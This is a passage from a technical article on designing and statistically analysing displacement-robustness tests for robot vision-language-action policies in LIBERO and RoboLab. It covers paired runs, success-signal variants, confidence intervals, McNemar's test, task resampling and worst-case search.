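The 0 cm runs, with objects in their usual positions, show whether the robot can do the task at all. In one RoboLab experiment, Yang and colleagues placed objects at random within 10, 20 or 30 cm of their usual positions before the start. π0.5 succeeded in 95%, 95% and 62.5% of runs, and π0-FAST, a related VLA, in 55%, 40% and 35%. The results table has no row for the usual positions, so π0-FAST's 55% could be due to the moves or to a general difficulty with the task.

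π0.5's scores there are much better than its scores after moves in LIBERO. The experiment used only two easy tasks, and many of the random moves were shorter than the limit. But this π0.5 had also learned from DROID, a large and varied collection of recordings from physical robots, which fits the earlier finding that variety in training helps.

As in LIBERO-Displace, the carton moves in one of eight compass directions at one of three moments: before the start, midway through the reach or just before the grasp. Each task has eight starting states. For each combination of distance and moment, every starting state gets a different direction, and the pairings rotate between combinations so that no state always goes with the same direction. With six distances, three moments and eight starting states, each task has 144 runs.

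Every move must leave the task possible. Software can check that the carton is still on the table, within reach, visible and clear of other objects. RoboLab's scene generator lets each new scene settle for 300 simulator steps and rejects it if an object shifts by more than about 2 cm. If the smallest deliberate move is 2 cm, that limit should be much tighter, perhaps 1 or 2 mm.

These checks don't prove that a robot can finish the task. A scripted controller that receives the true object positions provides better evidence. If it puts the moved carton in the basket, the task is feasible. If it fails, a person can try by remote control. The instruction must also still identify the right object, since a bowl "next to the ramekin" may no longer be next to it after a 10 cm move. The evaluator should remove unsuitable cases before running any model, as Zhang and colleagues did for LIBERO-MAX. Otherwise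 someone could discard the cases that a favoured model fails.

### Running each case with and without the move

As in LIBERO-MAX, the evaluator records one undisturbed run from each starting state, replays its actions up to the chosen moment, and then moves the carton. The 0 cm runs go through the same steps, including a "move" of zero length. Comparing them with the original recordings shows faults in the replay and how often a result changes by chance.

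The evaluator then compares each run in which the carton moves with the 0 cm run that has the same starting state and timing. If the robot never reaches the point at which the carton should move, the run still counts, because dropping such runs would favour models that often fail early.

A test needs some trials where the object moves before the first image, to separate the effect of its new position from the effect of a late move. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison for camera shifts, using 1,000 cases per model.

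| Model | No shift (%) | Shift before the start (%) | Shift during the task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2 | 1.3 | 12.4 |
| π0.5 | 79.5 | 51.3 | 55.3 |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5 | 68.8 | 72.6 |

The late camera shift did less harm than the early one for all three models, probably because the arm had already approached the object using the familiar view. In 106 cases, X-VLA succeeded with no shift and with a late one but failed with an early one. In 74 of these failures, its hand never came within 18 cm of the object. When the target moved instead, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* found that late shifts did more harm than early ones. A test without early shifts could easily lead a researcher to blame X-VLA's camera failures on slow reactions.

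The evaluator should also record how far each run gets. RoboLab divides a pick-and-place step into grasping, hovering over the destination, releasing and finishing, and gives partial credit for each. On its hardest tasks, π0.5 finished 13.5% of runs but averaged a score of 0.44 out of 1. In the carton test, credit lost at the grasping stage would suggest poor aim, while credit lost after a good grasp would suggest another cause. Measures of motion quality can reveal dropped objects and second grasps that the stage scores miss.

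### Varying the success signal

The same moves are then worth running with four versions of the success signal, while the robot model, cameras, instructions and time limit stay fixed.

| Version | What the robot receives after an attempt | When software reads the success predicate |
|---|---|---|
| External check | The true result | After each attempt and at the end |
| Self-check | A verdict from its own sensors | Only at the end |
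| No signal | Camera images without a verdict | Only at the end |
| False signal | "Success" after a chosen share of failures, and the true result otherwise | After each attempt and at the end |

In the no-signal version, nothing outside the robot model starts a new attempt, and the model continues until it stops or runs out of time. In the false-signal version, the evaluator can report 10%, 30% or all of the failures as successes. Some runs should repeat the same false report for the same mistake, as a faulty camera check might. The important result is how often the robot sees that the carton isn't in the basket and corrects the mistake despite the false report.

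An ordinary LIBERO run also contains a hidden success signal, because it ends as soon as the task's success condition is met. Grant and colleagues removed this signal from SPARK by having its software ignore the simulator's "done" flag and complete every movement. The self-check and no-signal versions need to do the same.

To find out whether an external check hides brittleness, the evaluator needs scores with and without the move for both kinds of check. Let $S_{\text{self}}(d)$ and $S_{\text{ext}}(d)$ be the success rates after a move of $d$ centimetres. The amount hidden at 10 cm is

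$$H = \big[S_{\text{self}}(0)-S_{\text{self}}(10)\big]-\big[S_{\text{ext}}(0)-S_{\text{ext}}(10)\big]$$

Grant and colleagues report three of these numbers for their scripted plan with both recovery methods. The plan succeeded in 82% of runs at 0 cm and 60% at 10 cm with self-checks, and in 74% at 10 cm with an external check. If the external check gave 84% at 0 cm, the loss would be 10 points with the external check and 22 with self-checks, so the external check would hide 12 points of the loss. If it gave 96%, the external check would hide none of the loss, because it would raise the score by 14 points whether or not the carton moved, and both losses would be 22 points.

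All versions need the same retry budget, for example three attempts within a fixed number of simulator steps. The evaluator should log each verdict, the time it arrived, the component that read it and what happened next. It should also score success on the first attempt separately.

A generous time limit allows success by trial and error. In *LIBERO-X*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 1.1 times the average time a person needs. Success rates rose when they relaxed tighter limits but levelled off beyond 1.3 times the human average. For moved objects, the evaluator should time people on the moved version, because correcting for the move takes time and a limit based on the undisturbed task could cut off good recoveries.

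### How precise is a success rate?

Suppose a robot succeeds in 63 of 70 runs, or 90%. The exact binomial method, also called the Clopper-Pearson method, finds the range of true success rates that fit this result. The lower limit $p_L$ is the rate at which 63 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit $p_U$ is the rate at which 63 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time:

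$$\sum_{k=63}^{70}\binom{70}{k}p_L^{\,k}(1-p_L)^{70-k}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{63}\binom{70}{k}p_U^{\,k}(1-p_U)^{70-k}=0.025$$

Solving these equations numerically gives a 95% interval from 80.5% to 95.9%. Nvidia uses this example to show how imprecise an estimate from 70 runs is. With the same 90% success rate over 1,030 runs, the interval narrows to 88.0–91.8%.

When a robot fails in all $n$ runs, the upper limit on its true success rate is $1-0.025^{1/n}$. OpenVLA's 0 successes in 45 runs after a 10 cm jump are therefore compatible with a true rate of up to 7.9%. With 0 successes in 10 runs, the limit is 30.8%.

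RoboLab's main results use ten runs per task. Yang and colleagues note that this makes a success rate near 50% on a single task uncertain by about ±30 points, and they recommend at least 100 runs to draw conclusions about individual tasks. Most entries on Nvidia's public leaderboard have ten runs per task and a few have 25, so the leaderboard is better for comparing overall scores than for finding the tasks a model can't do.

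### McNemar's test for paired runs

Paired runs call for a different calculation. These are MolmoAct2's results from the 8,000 pairs in LIBERO-MAX:

| | Succeeds with the change | Fails with the change |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without it | 5,091 | 1,336 |
| Fails without it | 264 | 1,309 |

The net change in success is (264 − 1,336) / 8,000 = −13.4 percentage points, and the conditional regression is 1,336 / (1,336 + 5,091) = 20.8%.

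McNemar's test checks whether such an imbalance between losses and gains could be due to chance. It excludes the 6,400 pairs in which both runs had the same result. If the change made no difference overall, each of the other 1,600 pairs would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The expected number of losses would be 800, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1600}/2=20$. The actual number is 26.8 standard deviations higher, and the exact probability of an imbalance at least this large in either direction is below $10^{-170}$.

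With fewer pairs, the split between losses and gains matters as much as the net change. If 100 pairs contain 12 losses and 3 gains, success falls by 9 percentage points and the exact two-sided p-value is 0.035. With 30 losses and 21 gains, the drop is the same but the p-value is about 0.26, so chance could plausibly explain it.

Pairing also reduces the number of runs needed. With pairing, the 95% interval for MolmoAct2's net change is about ±0.9 points. If the two sets of 8,000 runs had been unrelated, the interval would be about ±1.3 points, and researchers would need roughly twice as many runs for the same precision.

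The same reasoning can be used to choose the size of a test. If the two results differ in 20% of pairs, as they do for MolmoAct2, a test needs about 85 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 13.4-point drop, and about 625 for a 5-point drop. The carton design has 480 pairs at each distance across its 20 tasks, which would be enough to detect a drop of about 6 points if all the pairs were independent.

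Comparing many models also raises the risk of mistaking chance for a real difference. Fourteen models form 91 pairs, so testing each pair at a 5% threshold would produce four or five false differences on average even if all the models were equally good. Zhang and colleagues use Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/91, the next smallest with 0.05/90 and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its threshold.

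### Why tasks need resampling

Fifty runs of one task share the same objects, instruction and general layout, so they are a poor guide to how the robot would do on another task. For example, after the position change, MolmoAct2's success rates on the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, with 50 runs each, were 0, 72, 0, 60, 2, 0, 8, 100, 48 and 0%, for an average of 29%.

If all 500 runs were independent, the margin of error would be about ±4 points. To allow for differences between tasks, a computer draws ten tasks at random from the ten, with repeats allowed, and averages their scores. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the averages gives the interval. For MolmoAct2, this widens the margin to roughly ±22 points. Adding runs of the same ten tasks would barely narrow it, so the carton design uses 20 tasks with a few starting states each.

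Resampling tasks instead of individual cases widens the confidence interval less when researchers compare two conditions on the same tasks, but the interval still grows. In the camera experiment, X-VLA did 11.1 points better with a late shift than with an early one. The 95% interval runs from 9.2 to 13.1 when Zhang and colleagues resample individual cases, and from 6.4 to 17.0 when they resample the 40 underlying tasks.

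The narrower interval is still right for someone who cares only about those exact tasks, while the wider one is for someone who wants to know about similar tasks. Neither interval accounts for chance differences between training runs, which amounted to several points for π0.5 after object swaps. A claim about a training method therefore requires testing several separately trained copies of the model.

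### What random moves miss

Testing with random moves estimates a robot's average performance, but a robot can have a high average and still fail whenever the carton slides into one particular gap. If it fails in this way on 5% of the feasible moves, a test of 20 random moves has a 36% chance of including none of them, and a test that always uses the same eight directions can miss them every time.

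A worst-case search looks for these failures deliberately. If $S(d)$ is the success rate after displacement $d$, $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of feasible displacements and $r$ is the greatest distance allowed, the aim is to find

$$d^{*}=\arg\min_{d\in\mathcal{F},\ \lVert d\rVert\le r} S(d)$$

In practice, the search could work like this:

1. Test a coarse set of directions, distances and moments with a few runs each.
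2. Generate new moves close to those with the lowest success rates.
3. Discard any move after which the scripted controller or a person can't finish the task.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out.
5. Rerun the worst moves from starting states that the search didn't use.

The last step matters because the lowest score in a large set is partly bad luck. Suppose 50 moves all have a true success rate of 80%, and each gets ten runs. The lowest score will average about 49%.

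*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) applies this kind of search to object shapes. The method starts with an ordinary object and looks for small shape changes that make a robot policy fail at grasping, precise insertion or opening a drawer. A vision-language model can suggest which parts of the object to deform. In the grasping tests, its suggestions led to severe failures in fewer rounds than manual choices did, without larger deformations. In tests on physical robots, the grasping and insertion policies also performed worse on the shapes found in simulation. The same procedure could be used to search over positions, moving the object by centimetres instead of deforming it.

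The search should record damage as well as failure. *RedVLA* (2026), which applies red-teaming to VLAs, describes a robot that tried to open a middle drawer while the open drawer below blocked it. The arm hardly moved but kept pressing with a force of more than 100 newtons. In a position test, a case like this counts as a brittle plan only if the robot could still have opened the drawer.

RoboLab offers a first step that takes less work. Its sensitivity analysis uses runs with random positions to estimate which positions are most common among the successes. These were about half a metre from the robot, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the arm's reach. The analysis can help choose where to start a search, but it smooths over small gaps. Poor results near the edge of the arm's reach also aren't evidence of brittleness.

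### Keeping practice out of the test

The evaluator should hold back whole layouts for the scored runs, so that neither the model nor its developers have worked with them. New starting states within a familiar layout aren't enough, as the systems that practised on LIBERO-PRO showed. The test layouts should differ from the practice layouts by a greater distance than the gripper can absorb. Developers also need to disclose any scenes they used to tune prompts, skills or thresholds.

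RoboLab's original tests separate training from testing more thoroughly. Yang and colleagues took models trained on DROID's recordings of physical robots and tested them in simulated scenes. A low score may therefore partly reflect the simulator's unfamiliar look. They checked their ranking of the models against the one from RoboArena, which compares models on physical robots, and the two matched. But the comparison covers only four models, and two unrelated rankings of four would match about 4% of the time.

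Developers will still train on any fixed set of moves once it is public. *LIBERO-X* suggests that such training may not carry over to other tests. Wang and colleagues tested a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on more than 20,000 altered recordings from LIBERO-Plus. On the easiest level of LIBERO-X, where objects move only slightly, it succeeded in 0.9% of runs. The same model trained on 2,520 varied demonstrations made for LIBERO-X succeeded in 29.0%.

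Wang and colleagues credit the variety of those demonstrations, since LIBERO-Plus reuses LIBERO's original arm movements. But the second version had also trained on scenes much like those in the test, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety. The comparison does show that training on one set of altered scenes can be almost useless in another.

Training on moved objects is fair if the robot can then find them in new places. The evaluator can check this by drawing new distances and directions for each evaluation and withholding some objects, layouts and timings from training. RoboLab can automate part of this work. A language model proposes a scene, a program positions the objects, and the simulator checks that they stay put. In one trial, a language model wrote 812 tasks for 59 scenes. Scores on a new test set aren't directly comparable with scores on an old one, so the evaluator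 should rerun a few earlier models each time.

### What the test costs

The carton design needs 2,880 runs for each version of the success signal, or 11,520 for all four, plus the recordings. LIBERO-MAX needs 16,000 runs per model. The software page for *RoboLab* (2026) estimates 30 GPU hours per 100 tasks. A smaller test can be enough for early comparisons. LIBERO-MAX has a version with a tenth of the pairs, and its success rates and losses stayed within 2.4 points of the full results for all fourteen models.

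Tests on hardware are far slower. At the rate of the Pantograph trials mentioned earlier, about 107 a day on six robots, one version of the carton test would take 27 days. It is more realistic to search for harmful moves in simulation, then confirm the worst one on a physical arm with 50 pairs of trials. That would take about a day at the same rate and could detect a drop in success rate of roughly 25 percentage points, if the two trials had different results in 40% of the pairs.

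A physical arm never repeats a motion exactly, so paired trials can share only their starting arrangement. The operator should run the trials with moved and unmoved objects in random order so that changing light or a warming motor doesn't affect one group more than the other. The person who judges success shouldn't know which success signal the robot received.

### What a report should state

- The distance, direction and moment of each move, whether the object jumped or slid, and the success rate at 0 cm.
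- How the evaluator checked that each task remained feasible, and how many cases were removed.
- The number of pairs with each of the four possible outcomes, as well as the net change.
- Who or what read each verdict, when, and whether it could start a retry or end the run.
- The limits on attempts and time, and the success rate on the first attempt.
- The number of tasks, runs per task and trained copies of the model, with an interval that resamples tasks.
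- The worst feasible move found, and its success rate in fresh runs.
- Every scene used for training, practice or tuning.
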